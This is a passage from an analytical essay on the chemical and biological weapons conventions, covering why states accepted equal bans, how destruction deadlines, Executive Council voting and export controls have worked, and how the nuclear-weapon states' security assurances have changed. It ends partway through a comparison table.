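Julian Perry Robinson (2008), in *Bringing the CBW Conventions Closer Together*, wrote that Britain's reasons for separating biological from chemical weapons in 1968 were "still not entirely clear". Britain had ended its own offensive biological work in the 1950s, soon after it acquired the atomic bomb, so it had very little to give up. A biological treaty also looked easier to obtain, because it would not cover the gas that both superpowers had stockpiled for a war in Europe.

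Mulley presented a full draft convention on 10 July 1969, according to his statement to Parliament in Hansard (1969). The Geneva Protocol had banned use, and the new draft would also ban production and possession, according to the government's statement in Hansard's *Chemical and biological warfare*. A week earlier, the American ambassador in Geneva had said that the Americans were "not clear in our own minds" about a separate biological treaty, according to a chronology by CBW Events. Only Canada had endorsed the British plan before Nixon did in November.

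The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. They reasonably worried that governments would feel less pressure to deal with chemical weapons once they had dealt with biological ones, and later events bore this out. In the spring of 1971 the Soviet Union changed its position and proposed a biological convention. Wright thinks Nixon's decision may have helped persuade the Soviets that the Americans were serious. The negotiators finished the text that September.

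### Keeping cheap weapons from weaker states

Biological weapons also threatened the great powers because other states could afford them. The council's staff believed that virtually any industrial nation could produce them. Wright quotes an observer who argued in 1964 that such weapons would do less to strengthen the big powers than to give dozens of weak countries great destructive capability, and that great powers had an interest in keeping war very expensive. In October 1969 Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, told a Washington symposium that the spread of chemical and biological weapons would erode the advantages the United States drew from its nuclear and conventional forces. Wright thinks this motive may have been decisive.

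The wish to deny biological weapons to other states was a good reason to want a treaty. If the Americans had merely distrusted the weapons, they could have just destroyed their own, whereas a convention bound other states too. But the great powers had the same motive in the nuclear case. Panofsky called nuclear weapons the "great equalizer" because they narrow the gap between weak and strong nations, and the NPT was an attempt to prevent that. This motive therefore cannot explain why the chemical and biological treaties set the same rules for every state and the NPT does not. The great powers could offer to give up biological weapons because they expected to lose almost nothing, and an equal ban was easier for other governments to accept. An equal ban on nuclear weapons would have required the great powers to give up arsenals on which they relied.

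A related view is that nuclear weapons took over the strategic role of threatening an enemy's whole population from the other two. Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested this with new data on which states had sought or possessed each type of weapon over time. They found that among states still pursuing weapons, those interested in one type generally tended to want the others too. But once a state had acquired nuclear weapons, it became less interested in the other types and sometimes gave them up.

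That result supports the military-utility thesis, since it suggests that a good substitute reduces demand, but the quality of the data is a problem. One chapter of *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi 2021), a Dutch doctoral dissertation, treats the Horowitz and Narang dataset as a case of "threat inflation", and Poor Toulabi compiled his own dataset for a new test. He mentions Libya, where a biological programme that Western governments had long suspected turned out never to have existed. Such mistakes could easily distort the results, because a government suspected of seeking one forbidden weapon is often suspected of seeking all three, so false reports would make the weapons look more like complements than they are. The finding about states that already have nuclear weapons is probably less vulnerable, but it rests on about ten countries, most of which were also strong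 in other ways.

### Moral revulsion

Many people would say, more simply, that governments banned gas and germs because they found them abhorrent. The political scientist Richard Price developed the scholarly version of this argument in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He traces the taboo to the Hague conference of 1899, where a number of powers renounced shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. No army had yet tried such shells in battle, so governments condemned gas before they could know how useful it would be. Price argues that the stigma survived the gas attacks of the First World War, and that governments which used gas afterwards felt obliged to deny or excuse it.

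The history of 1899 can also support the opposite argument. States gave up little by renouncing a weapon that nobody had, and when the armies of 1915 thought that gas might break the deadlock in the trenches, they used it. On ACOUP, Devereaux makes the same argument about the Second World War. Most of the major powers held large stocks of gas, and he doubts that moral scruples would have stopped Stalin from using it when German troops were outside Moscow. He also plays down fear of retaliation, because those governments had already escalated in every other way they could. But this understates the role of retaliation, since Britain and Germany could each have gassed the other's cities, while Japan did use chemical weapons in China, which had none to use in return.

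Price is more persuasive when he questions whether a weapon's utility is fixed, and the American review supports him. The council's staff reported that NATO's members and Congress could not be expected to pay for a proper chemical force, and that existing stocks amounted to "doing enough to arouse criticism" without providing an effective capability. They also judged that announcing a policy of using gas first would be too damaging politically. Popular disgust had therefore made gas less useful to the American army by limiting where it could store gas, how much it could buy and what it could threaten to do. A taboo may help to bring about a ban in this way, by reducing a weapon's utility.

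The moral explanation does not easily account for nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American leaders have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945 partly because using them came to seem unacceptable. Some of her best evidence concerns leaders who resented this restriction. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. But Tannenwald is explaining why states have not used nuclear weapons, and states have still kept them. If revulsion alone could produce a total ban, nuclear weapons would probably have been banned first, given the destruction of Hiroshima.

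### Iraq, Syria and the secret Soviet programme

Iraq used gas on a large scale in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and the Syrian government used it in the civil war that began in 2011. Both states had joined the Geneva Protocol. In Devereaux's view, they turned to gas because their armies were weak and it compared well with the other weapons they had. Iraq tried to fight a war of movement, failed, and then used gas against massed Iranian infantry, some of whom had no rifles. Syria's forces were besieging cities full of unprotected civilians, and their alternative to gas was often a barrel packed with explosives and scrap metal.

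This fits Devereaux's thesis that great powers ban weapons that are no longer useful to them and may then enforce the ban on smaller states, which bear more of the burden. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus. Russia's conduct in Ukraine fits less well. When a reader asked about that war, Devereaux replied that gas would do little to alter the balance between two modern armies. But in May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of fortified positions, which suggests that even a great power may find some use for gas when its army is stuck.

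The Soviet biological programme is a much harder case. The Soviet Union helped to write the BWC, then secretly expanded the work it had promised to end. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

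The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, yet it spent heavily on biological weapons after agreeing to a total ban. Some Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and leading scientists who wanted money for genetics had encouraged the armed forces to see promise in the field. This doesn't prove that the weapons would have been useful in war, but it does show that two governments with similar arsenals can judge a weapon's usefulness differently.

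The case also refutes the thesis if "accepts" means only "signs". The BWC provided for no inspections, so the Soviet Union could sign it without giving up anything. A government that values a weapon may still join a ban that nobody can verify, because it benefits when other states comply and hopes its own violations will go undetected. The thesis is therefore defensible only for bans that a great power intends to obey.

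### Are nuclear weapons useless too?

Ward Wilson, an American campaigner against nuclear weapons, accepts that governments will not give up weapons they think they need, but he denies that they need nuclear weapons. In *Yes, nuclear weapons are immoral. They're also, practically speaking, useless*, Wilson (2023) argues that moral appeals have failed for 78 years because most people believe that nuclear weapons keep them safe. He says abolitionists should show that this belief is wrong before making moral arguments.

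Wilson has good evidence that nuclear weapons are of limited use on the battlefield. When Eisenhower considered using them in Korea, the army's chief of staff was "very skeptical", because the enemy was well dug in and recent tests had shown that entrenched soldiers could survive close to an explosion. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi forces. They found that seriously damaging a single armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, and Powell had the analysis destroyed. In *How to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*, Wilson explains that this is because most military targets are no larger than a building and soldiers spread out. He thinks a battlefield is more like Nebraska, with 24 people per square mile, than New York City, with about 27,000.

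Tannenwald also studied Korea and the Gulf War, but attributes the restraint there to a taboo, while Wilson attributes it to practical calculation. The two accounts are compatible, because a general who expects little from a weapon has no reason to defy public opinion by using it. Both explain decisions about using nuclear weapons in war, whereas governments keep them mainly to deter.

Wilson is much less convincing on deterrence. He argues that it must eventually fail because the people who run it make mistakes. That is a serious argument that nuclear weapons are dangerous, but a dangerous weapon can still be useful. He also describes attacking a nuclear-armed country as suicidal, and one reader of the 2023 article replied that this amounts to admitting that nuclear weapons deter. Other readers brought up Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and whose government fell in 2011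 after a NATO bombing campaign. North Korea kept its weapons and has not been invaded. Two cases can't prove that the weapons made the difference, but governments still conclude that they did, and will decide about a ban based on that belief.

### How far the thesis holds

Low military utility is not enough to get a weapon banned. The American review of 1969 found the case for nerve gas doubtful, yet the United States kept its stockpile and started producing chemical weapons again in December 1987 after an eighteen-year pause. By 1979, according to Wright, American and Soviet negotiators had broadly agreed on what a chemical treaty should cover and on the use of on-site inspection, but relations between the two countries then deteriorated. Neither side wanted to be without gas while the other had it, so a treaty had to wait until both trusted inspections enough to disarm together. Low utility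 has not led to a treaty banning short-range nuclear weapons either, although Wilson notes that President George H. W. Bush withdrew almost all of those in Europe in 1991 without a revolt by his officers.

There is a better case that low utility is necessary. Devereaux points to the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, weapons that many people find as repellent as gas. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither, because their armed forces still expect to use them. Britain and France have joined both, which looks like a counterexample, but Devereaux answers that they can count on American weapons as a substitute in a major war. This is plausible, but if one can always find a substitute after the event, anything a great power gives up will appear to have had little utility. To avoid arguing in a circle, one needs evidence of low utility from before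 the decision. The American papers of 1969 provide it for biological weapons and, in part, for chemical weapons.

On that evidence, a great power will almost never accept and keep a total ban on a weapon unless the weapon is of little use to it. No treaty open to all states has yet led a great power to destroy a weapon that its own planners thought irreplaceable. Revulsion and the wish to disarm weaker states help explain why governments sought the bans when they did, but neither has been enough to make a great power give up a weapon it relies on.

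A weapon's usefulness can also change after a ban is in place. Since 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. Devereaux expects that gas would return if someone developed an agent that defeated modern protective equipment. In 1974 testimony that Wright quotes, Fred Iklé, the head of the American arms control agency, urged the Senate to approve the BWC. He warned that without a ban, advances in biology might raise fears that they would be misused for weapons, and that such fears could foster secrecy and competition in a field that ought to benefit mankind.

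## How equal are the chemical and biological bans in practice?

The CWC nearly had a privileged class of members, as the NPT does. On 25 September 1989 President George H. W. Bush told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would destroy 98 per cent of its chemical weapons within eight years of a treaty's entry into force, provided the Soviet Union joined. It would destroy the remaining 2 per cent by the end of the tenth year only if every state capable of making chemical weapons had signed. Bush said that more than twenty states had such weapons or could make them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Challenges Soviets to Cut Chemical Arms by 80%*. If any one of them had refused to sign, the United States could have kept its last 2 per cent.

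UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide the United Nations' disarmament research institute produced during the talks, put the American reserve at 500 to 800 tons of agent. Libya, one of the states that most worried Washington, later declared about 25 tons of mustard gas. The American government wanted to be able to respond in kind to a gas attack by a state outside the treaty. It also hoped the reserve would pressure such states to join, since they could get rid of the reserve only by signing.

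Diplomats from poorer countries had feared something like this. Four months before Bush's speech, Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Kamal, 1989) that their greatest fear was another non-proliferation treaty "creating two classes of states", in which "responsible" rich countries would keep their stocks and everyone else would merely promise not to acquire any. In 1987 France had proposed a milder version, which would have let any party make and hold a limited "security stockpile" until the last two years of the destruction period. It withdrew the idea after almost every other delegation objected.

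The Soviet Union at first rejected the 2 per cent condition too, then changed its mind. In June 1990 the two governments agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by 2002, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*. They also proposed that the treaty's parties meet in the eighth year to decide whether to destroy what was left. States that declared chemical weapons before the end of 1991 would have a veto over that decision, and so far only the United States and the Soviet Union had declared any. Like the NPT, the proposal used a date to separate the privileged states from the rest.

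The non-aligned states were indignant and most American allies were unhappy. They thought the reserve would repel the states it was meant to attract, because a government that doubted the great powers' intentions would wait to see whether they disarmed before signing, while the United States waited for that government to sign. The plan also suggested that a serious army still needed chemical weapons.

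Bush gave way on 13 May 1991. His *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush, 1991) committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying its whole stockpile within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, and renounced the use of gas even in retaliation. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported that his officials now admitted the reserve had been extremely unpopular in Geneva, where only the Soviets had backed it. Many observers also concluded from the Gulf War, which had ended that February, that conventional firepower was enough against an enemy armed with gas. The objections to the reserve therefore had the most effect after it had lost most of its value. Even so, the Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* urged Bush to withdraw his offer and keep a small arsenal for retaliation.

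Bush proposed instead that parties put pressure on states outside the treaty by refusing to sell them materials related to chemical weapons. The final text includes a version of this, which bans parties from trading the most dangerous listed chemicals with non-parties. Every party can apply that penalty, whereas only two could have used a reserve to apply pressure.

### Twenty-six years of destruction

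Eight states eventually declared chemical weapons stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. Russia and the United States held well over nine-tenths of the total. In 1991, poorer governments demanded not to have to pay for monitoring the destruction of the superpowers' weapons, and the rule that possessors pay for inspection met this demand.

Destruction was much slower than the negotiators had expected. The Soviet Union had no working destruction plant in 1989, and Russia struggled for years to pay for one. In the United States, people living near the depots opposed burning nerve gas. In *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023), a citizens' representative in Kentucky said the main difficulty had been persuading the army to break the agent down chemically instead of burning it. In December 2006 the parties granted extensions to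 five of the six states that then possessed chemical weapons, according to OPCW's *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006). OPCW figures show that by the end of 2011, four months before the final deadline, the United States had destroyed 90 per cent of its most dangerous category of weapons, Russia 60 per cent and Libya 54 per cent.

The parties had to decide how to respond to two great powers, Russia and the United States, that were going to miss a clear deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. In OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), a decision adopted that December, they told Libya, Russia and the United States to finish "in the shortest time possible" and to name a completion date. The three states also had to report at every regular session of the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing board, and receive visits from its members. The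 decision did not state that missing the deadline would violate the treaty, and it recorded that the delay had nothing to do with the three states' commitment to disarm.

The vote was 101 to 1, with Iran, which Iraq had attacked with gas in the 1980s, voting against. Its ambassador called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" and accused Washington of wanting "another discriminatory system", according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*. He did not mention Russia, which was much further behind. Sergey Batsanov, formerly the chief Soviet and Russian negotiator, thought Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme than with chemical weapons.

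Iran was nevertheless right that the text allows no exception to the final deadline. The other parties were lenient partly because nobody could have forced the two largest possessors to go faster, and partly because inspectors could see that the work was continuing. Libya received the same terms, which counts against the charge of favouritism. Syria's treatment is better evidence of favouritism. When Syria joined in 2013, the Council gave it until the middle of 2014 to eliminate about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries made this easier by removing most of the chemicals and helping to destroy them, but Syria had far less say in the pace than Russia or America.

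Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years after the final deadline. OPCW (2023) reports a verified total of 72,304 tonnes destroyed, which includes only weapons that governments declared. Rozei notes that Russia and Syria have both been accused of keeping secret stocks. But no class of states now openly and lawfully keeps chemical weapons, as one does with nuclear weapons.

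### Seats, votes and vetoes

Kamal also worried that the rich countries would take more than their share of the Executive Council. He expected them to ask for permanent seats for the five permanent members of the Security Council, or for extra weight for countries with large chemical industries. They got some of that extra weight. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, the parties elect the Council's 41 members for two-year terms. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Eastern Europe five, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and the Western group ten, while one seat rotates between Asia and Latin America. Each region should normally give some of its seats to its members with the largest chemical industries, for a total of 16 seats.

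A country such as Germany, Japan or the United States can therefore expect to sit on the Council almost continuously, while a small African state may wait many years for a turn. The Western group has one seat for about every three of its members and Africa one for about every six. The seats are divided unequally because countries with large industries also receive most of the inspections. These countries' seats are still less secure than permanent ones, and in November 2023 Russia failed to win election for the first time since the treaty entered into force. Once all declared weapons and production plants are gone, a majority of the Council may ask for a review of how the seats are divided.

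No member of the OPCW's Executive Council has a veto. Each has one vote, and a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the whole Council, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. FDD (2021), a hawkish Washington think tank, studied OPCW voting and counted 27 parties that tended to side with Russia and 38 that often abstained. It found that Russia had delayed decisions since 2017 but had not stopped the organisation's work. In 2017 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to renew the team that identified who had used gas in Syria. In June 2018 the parties to the CWC voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

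The BWC offers no such way round a veto. A party that suspects another of cheating may consult it, call a meeting of the parties or complain to the Security Council, which can order an investigation. The Council's five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five recognised nuclear-weapon states, can each veto an investigation into themselves or an ally. So although the BWC's prohibitions are the same for every party, its enforcement privileges the same five states that the NPT does. A complaint against one of them is close to pointless, and the Soviet Union, which cheated on the largest scale, never faced one.

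Only one party has ever used the procedure. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Council to investigate. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without the three Western vetoes. If good evidence had won Russia those nine votes, any one of the vetoes would still have blocked the investigation.

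The United Nations Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate reports that someone has used chemical or biological weapons. No state can veto an investigation, but the experts need access to the sites of the alleged attacks. In 1980, the General Assembly asked for an inquiry into alleged attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, but the team never reached the sites. UNIDIR records that the team had to rely on interviews and medical samples in Pakistan and Thailand, and that its reports were inconclusive.

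A powerful state can also weaken equal rules through its own law. The 1998 American act implementing the CWC lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no party a right to refuse a challenge inspection. The United States was also years late in declaring its chemical industry. According to the Acronym Institute, European governments complained that the delay left them with close to 60 per cent of all industry inspections. No party has yet requested a challenge inspection, so the president's power to refuse one is untested.

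### The promise of peaceful cooperation

Many of the chemicals needed for weapons also go into pesticides, plastics and medicines, and the same plant can often make either weapons or civilian products. Zanders and French (1999) point out in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that a treaty mainly about disarmament therefore matters a great deal to countries trying to build an industry. Article XI of the CWC bars parties from keeping restrictions on each other that are incompatible with the convention and would impede peaceful trade in chemicals. Article X of the BWC contains a similar commitment for biology.

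Many developing countries say that the Australia Group breaks both promises. Western governments set up this informal group of exporting countries in 1985, after Iraq had bought ingredients for its chemical weapons on the open market. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, organisms and equipment that they will not export without a licence, and tell one another when they refuse one. By December 1988 nineteen countries were controlling nine chemicals and had put 35 more on a warning list. The group now has more than forty members and much longer lists. Iran and Pakistan, among others, object that a state can accept every duty in the CWC, open its factories to inspectors and still be judged unfit to buy a reactor vessel by a group it cannot join.

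The exporters reply that the conventions forbid them to help anyone make the weapons, and that they cannot comply without knowing where their goods go. The scandal over Rabta, a Libyan plant that German firms had helped to build, is a strong example. A chronology of it appeared in the same issue of the bulletin as Kamal's complaints. Libya said the plant made medicines and offered to let in inspectors. The American government refused the offer, saying a single visit would prove nothing because the Libyans could quickly make a weapons plant look like a pharmaceutical one.

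This argument justified controls better before the CWC took effect in 1997 than it does now. Once a country accepts regular inspections, a supplier has less reason to act on its own suspicions. In 1992 the Australia Group promised to review its controls, aiming to remove them for CWC parties that were fully complying, but its lists have grown since then. Suppliers can still argue that routine inspections cover only declared sites and listed chemicals, and that the biological ban has no inspections at all. Neither side has published enough about refused licences to show how much legitimate trade the controls prevent. The resentment may be out of proportion to the economic loss, because it is partly about who decides whether a country can be trusted.

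The dispute has also held back verification of the BWC. When governments tried in the 1990s to add inspections modelled on the CWC's, some wanted an end to export controls in return. Ward (2004), a critic of those talks, wrote that some delegations refused to agree to a text until they got what they demanded, which would have left the United States to choose between abandoning the effort and accepting a harmful protocol. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that it would endanger business and defence secrets without catching cheats.

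### Why Egypt stays outside

The four states that have not joined the CWC are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified. Egypt has never signed, and says it will not give up a chemical option while Israel keeps nuclear weapons and remains outside the NPT. It does not object to the convention's terms. Kamal described this position in 1989, when several Arab governments held it. They asked why they alone should give up a means of mass destruction when nobody was pressing Israel to do the same. Egypt has also signed the BWC but never ratified it.

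Egypt's experience with the NPT made it more stubborn about the CWC. It ratified the NPT in 1981 without getting anything from Israel in return, and many Egyptian diplomats came to think they had given away their best leverage. The CWC gave them another chance to withhold agreement. Its equal terms could not satisfy them, because they objected to Israel having nuclear weapons when Egypt had none.

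This has failed as a bargaining tactic. Most Arab states had joined the CWC by the early 2000s, Syria followed in 2013, and Israel's nuclear policy has not changed. Israel has cited its neighbours' chemical weapons as a reason not to ratify. Egypt may also have reasons beyond the one it states. Its forces used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and because chemical weapons inspectors have no right to enter the country, outsiders cannot tell whether it still has a stockpile. A government that wanted to keep one would find the nuclear argument convenient. But Egypt has made the same argument for more than thirty years, including at the NPT's review conferences, so it is probably not just a pretext.

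### The two conventions in 2025 and 2026

With the declared stockpiles gone, politics at the OPCW is mainly about hidden weapons and the use of chemical weapons. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, Syria's new government invited back the inspectors, who had more than a hundred suspected sites to examine besides the 26 that the old government had declared. The OPCW also found riot-control gas, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare, in samples that Ukraine had collected at the front. It published its third report on the subject in June 2025. Because Ukraine had asked only for technical help, the OPCW did not identify in its reports who had used the gas, and Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other.

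The BWC's parties are still arguing about inspections. In December 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, which hoped to finish by the end of 2025. In December 2024 the group came close to agreeing on two new bodies, one to advise on scientific developments and one to organise cooperation under Article X, but Russian objections prevented consensus. The two bodies were paired because many developing countries would not accept the first without the second. The group had still not finished in August 2026. Its consensus rule gives every party an effective veto, which treats them all equally but makes agreement very hard.

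The United States has changed its stated position since 2001. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC, using a verification system based on artificial intelligence. The parties would still have to agree on who supplies the data, who runs the system and who acts on its findings, which are the questions on which the earlier talks broke down.

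### Which grievances equal rules remove

India and Pakistan provide the best evidence that equal rules matter. Both stayed out of the NPT but joined the CWC. In 1997 India declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes, having previously denied that it had any, and it destroyed all of it by 2009. Pakistan ratified a few months after India's declaration. Neither could object, as India does to the NPT, that the treaty required it to give up weapons others might keep. The comparison is imperfect because both countries were developing nuclear weapons and had little need for chemical ones. Even with equal rules, they might not have joined if chemical weapons had mattered more to them.

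The negotiators could address Kamal's fears about two classes of states and permanent Council seats because both depended on the treaty's wording. They could do much less about export controls, which depend on who makes the equipment, or about Israel's nuclear weapons. Kamal also worried that a state that gave up chemical weapons would face a neighbour that had not. He wanted a binding duty to help such a state, and noted that almost all the rich countries had avoided the expense. The CWC obliges every party to offer some form of assistance against chemical attack, but each party may choose what to offer, and a contribution to a voluntary fund is enough.

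## Can states without nuclear weapons rely on promises not to attack them with such weapons?

A state that gives up chemical weapons under the CWC has to fear a gas attack only from governments that cheat or stay outside the treaty. A non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT also has to consider five governments that could attack it with nuclear weapons without breaking the treaty. Many such states have therefore asked for promises to make up for the deterrent they renounced. In a negative security assurance, a nuclear-armed state promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them. In a positive one, it promises to help a state that faces a nuclear attack or threat. A two-tier agreement on any other dangerous technology, including AI, would probably prompt demands for similar promises.

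No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no nuclear-weapon state has broken a promise not to use one. It is much harder to say whether the promises had anything to do with this. Most of them have exceptions, and none covers attacks with conventional weapons, like those on Ukraine and Iran.

### Promises made outside the treaty

The NPT's preamble recalls the United Nations Charter's general ban on force, but its articles contain neither kind of assurance. In February 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed a clause banning the use of nuclear weapons against parties that had none of their own and none on their territory. The clause would not have protected West Germany, where the United States kept warheads, and Washington rejected it. A promise without the condition about territory would have constrained NATO, which was prepared to answer a conventional attack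 by the Warsaw Pact with nuclear weapons. It would have covered every member of the pact except the Soviet Union, since the others had no nuclear weapons of their own.

The superpowers and Britain offered a positive assurance instead. As the Federation of American Scientists (1996) recounts, each said it would seek immediate Security Council action to assist any non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT that suffered or was threatened with nuclear aggression. The Council welcomed these statements in resolution 255 on 19 June 1968, by ten votes to none, with France, India, Pakistan, Brazil and Algeria abstaining.

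Resolution 255 had an obvious weakness, because each permanent member of the Security Council could veto help for a country it had attacked. In 1968 the only nuclear power the Council might have acted against was the government in Beijing, which had no veto until it gained China's seat in 1971. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, had good reason to think the assurance was worth little.

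The negative assurances came ten years later, in 1978, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each declared that it would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States and Britain excluded any state that attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear power, while the Soviet Union excluded states with nuclear weapons on their soil. Each side therefore kept the option of using nuclear weapons against the other's allies. China had pledged in 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test, never to use nuclear weapons first.

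Non-nuclear states wanted a single binding text. *1995 Review and Extension Conference*, a Federation of American Scientists background paper for the NPT's extension conference, records that the disarmament committee in Geneva set up a group on assurances in 1979 and re-established it every year but one. The group never produced an agreement. In 1990, a dispute over the lack of negative assurances helped prevent the fourth review conference from agreeing on a final declaration, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, a history of the conferences by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA.

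The five nuclear-weapon states had a stronger reason to make new promises in 1995, when they wanted the other parties to extend the treaty. They issued new declarations in early April, shortly before the conference opened. In its declaration, reproduced in a collection by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), France said it had tried to harmonise its wording with that of the other nuclear powers. It also said it was natural that the promise should benefit NPT members, since they had formally committed not to acquire the weapons. The American, British, French and Russian promises now closely resembled one another, and all four kept the exception for an attack in alliance with a nuclear-weapon state. China's promise had no exception.

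On 11 April the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 984, set out in its *Security assurances* (1995). The resolution recognised that NPT members without nuclear weapons had a legitimate interest in assurances, and took note of the five declarations without turning them into law. The Council again gave a positive assurance, promising to act immediately under the Charter if anyone attacked or threatened such a state with nuclear weapons. This disappointed the non-aligned states, according to *Negative security assurances* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the United Nations. United Nations conference records show that at the extension conference a few days later, Egypt proposed a collective commitment to remedy the resolution's "fundamental shortcomings" and Myanmar circulated a draft protocol on assurances. The conference adopted neither, and agreed in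 its "Principles and Objectives" only that the parties should consider further steps, which could include a binding instrument.

### Binding promises by region

Some states have obtained binding assurances through treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones, whose members ban the weapons from their territory. These zones cover Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Each treaty has a protocol in which the five nuclear-weapon states can promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members. Ratifying a protocol makes this promise a legal obligation, which a state can't change by publishing a new policy paper.

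All five nuclear-weapon states have ratified the protocol for Latin America. China, France, Russia and Britain have also ratified those for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. The United States signed the South Pacific and African protocols in 1996 and the Central Asian one in 2014, but the Senate has approved none of the three. No nuclear-weapon state has signed the protocol for Southeast Asia. It would ban the use of nuclear weapons from within the zone as well as against its members, and the zone includes wide areas of sea where the great powers operate submarines. China has said it is ready to sign first.

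Even ratification leaves room for exceptions. When ratifying some of the protocols, Britain, France and Russia attached statements that keep much the same exceptions as their national declarations. When the United States signed the African protocol in April 1996, a White House official said the protocol would not limit American options against a member that attacked with weapons of mass destruction. At the time, Washington suspected Libya of building an underground chemical weapons plant.

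### What each of the five promises now

China's pledge is the most generously worded. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office repeated that China would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear-weapon state or nuclear-weapon-free zone under any circumstances. The pledge isn't limited to NPT members and doesn't depend on how a state behaves. But other states can't verify that China would keep it, and the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the white paper explained little about why China is enlarging its arsenal so quickly. The pledge also doesn't clearly cover Taiwan, because China does not regard Taiwan as a state.

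In 2010, the United States dropped the exception for attacks in alliance with a nuclear power and limited its promise to NPT members that comply with their non-proliferation obligations. Defence Secretary Robert Gates said that "all options are on the table" for states such as Iran and North Korea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Less Ambiguous*. The nuclear reviews of 2018 and 2022 kept the promise in this form, although the 2018 review reserved a right to adjust it if non-nuclear threats grew. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang 2026) reports that Pentagon officials said in August 2026 that declaratory policy would not change, even as they prepared to recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes. In March, the official in charge, Elbridge Colby, had praised the declaratory policy of the first Trump term, according to the Arms Control Association's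 *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. It is therefore not entirely clear whether the 2018 reservation is back in force.

Britain made a similar change. In 1996 its government still listed the exception for attacks made together with a nuclear-weapon state (Hansard, 1996). The assurance in the UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) instead excludes any state in "material breach" of its non-proliferation obligations. France told the NPT parties in 2026 that its assurances apply to members that respect their non-proliferation commitments.

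None of these texts names a body to decide whether a state has complied. The IAEA's board can find a country in breach of its safeguards agreement, but the assurances do not require such a finding, so the government that made the promise can decide when it lapses.

Russia has changed its policy the most, though it has not formally withdrawn its promise. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) does not mention the 1995 assurance. It treats aggression by a non-nuclear state "with the participation or support of a nuclear state" as a joint attack by both. It also reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version set a higher threshold for conventional attacks, a threat to "the very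 existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The 2024 doctrine also allows a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack, and it does not exempt attackers that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, although the 1995 promise covered such states.

| | Whom the promise covers | Exceptions and reserved rights | Legal force |
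|---|---|---|---|
| China | All non-nuclear-weapon states and all nuclear-weapon-free zones | None | Political declaration; treaty duty in four zones |
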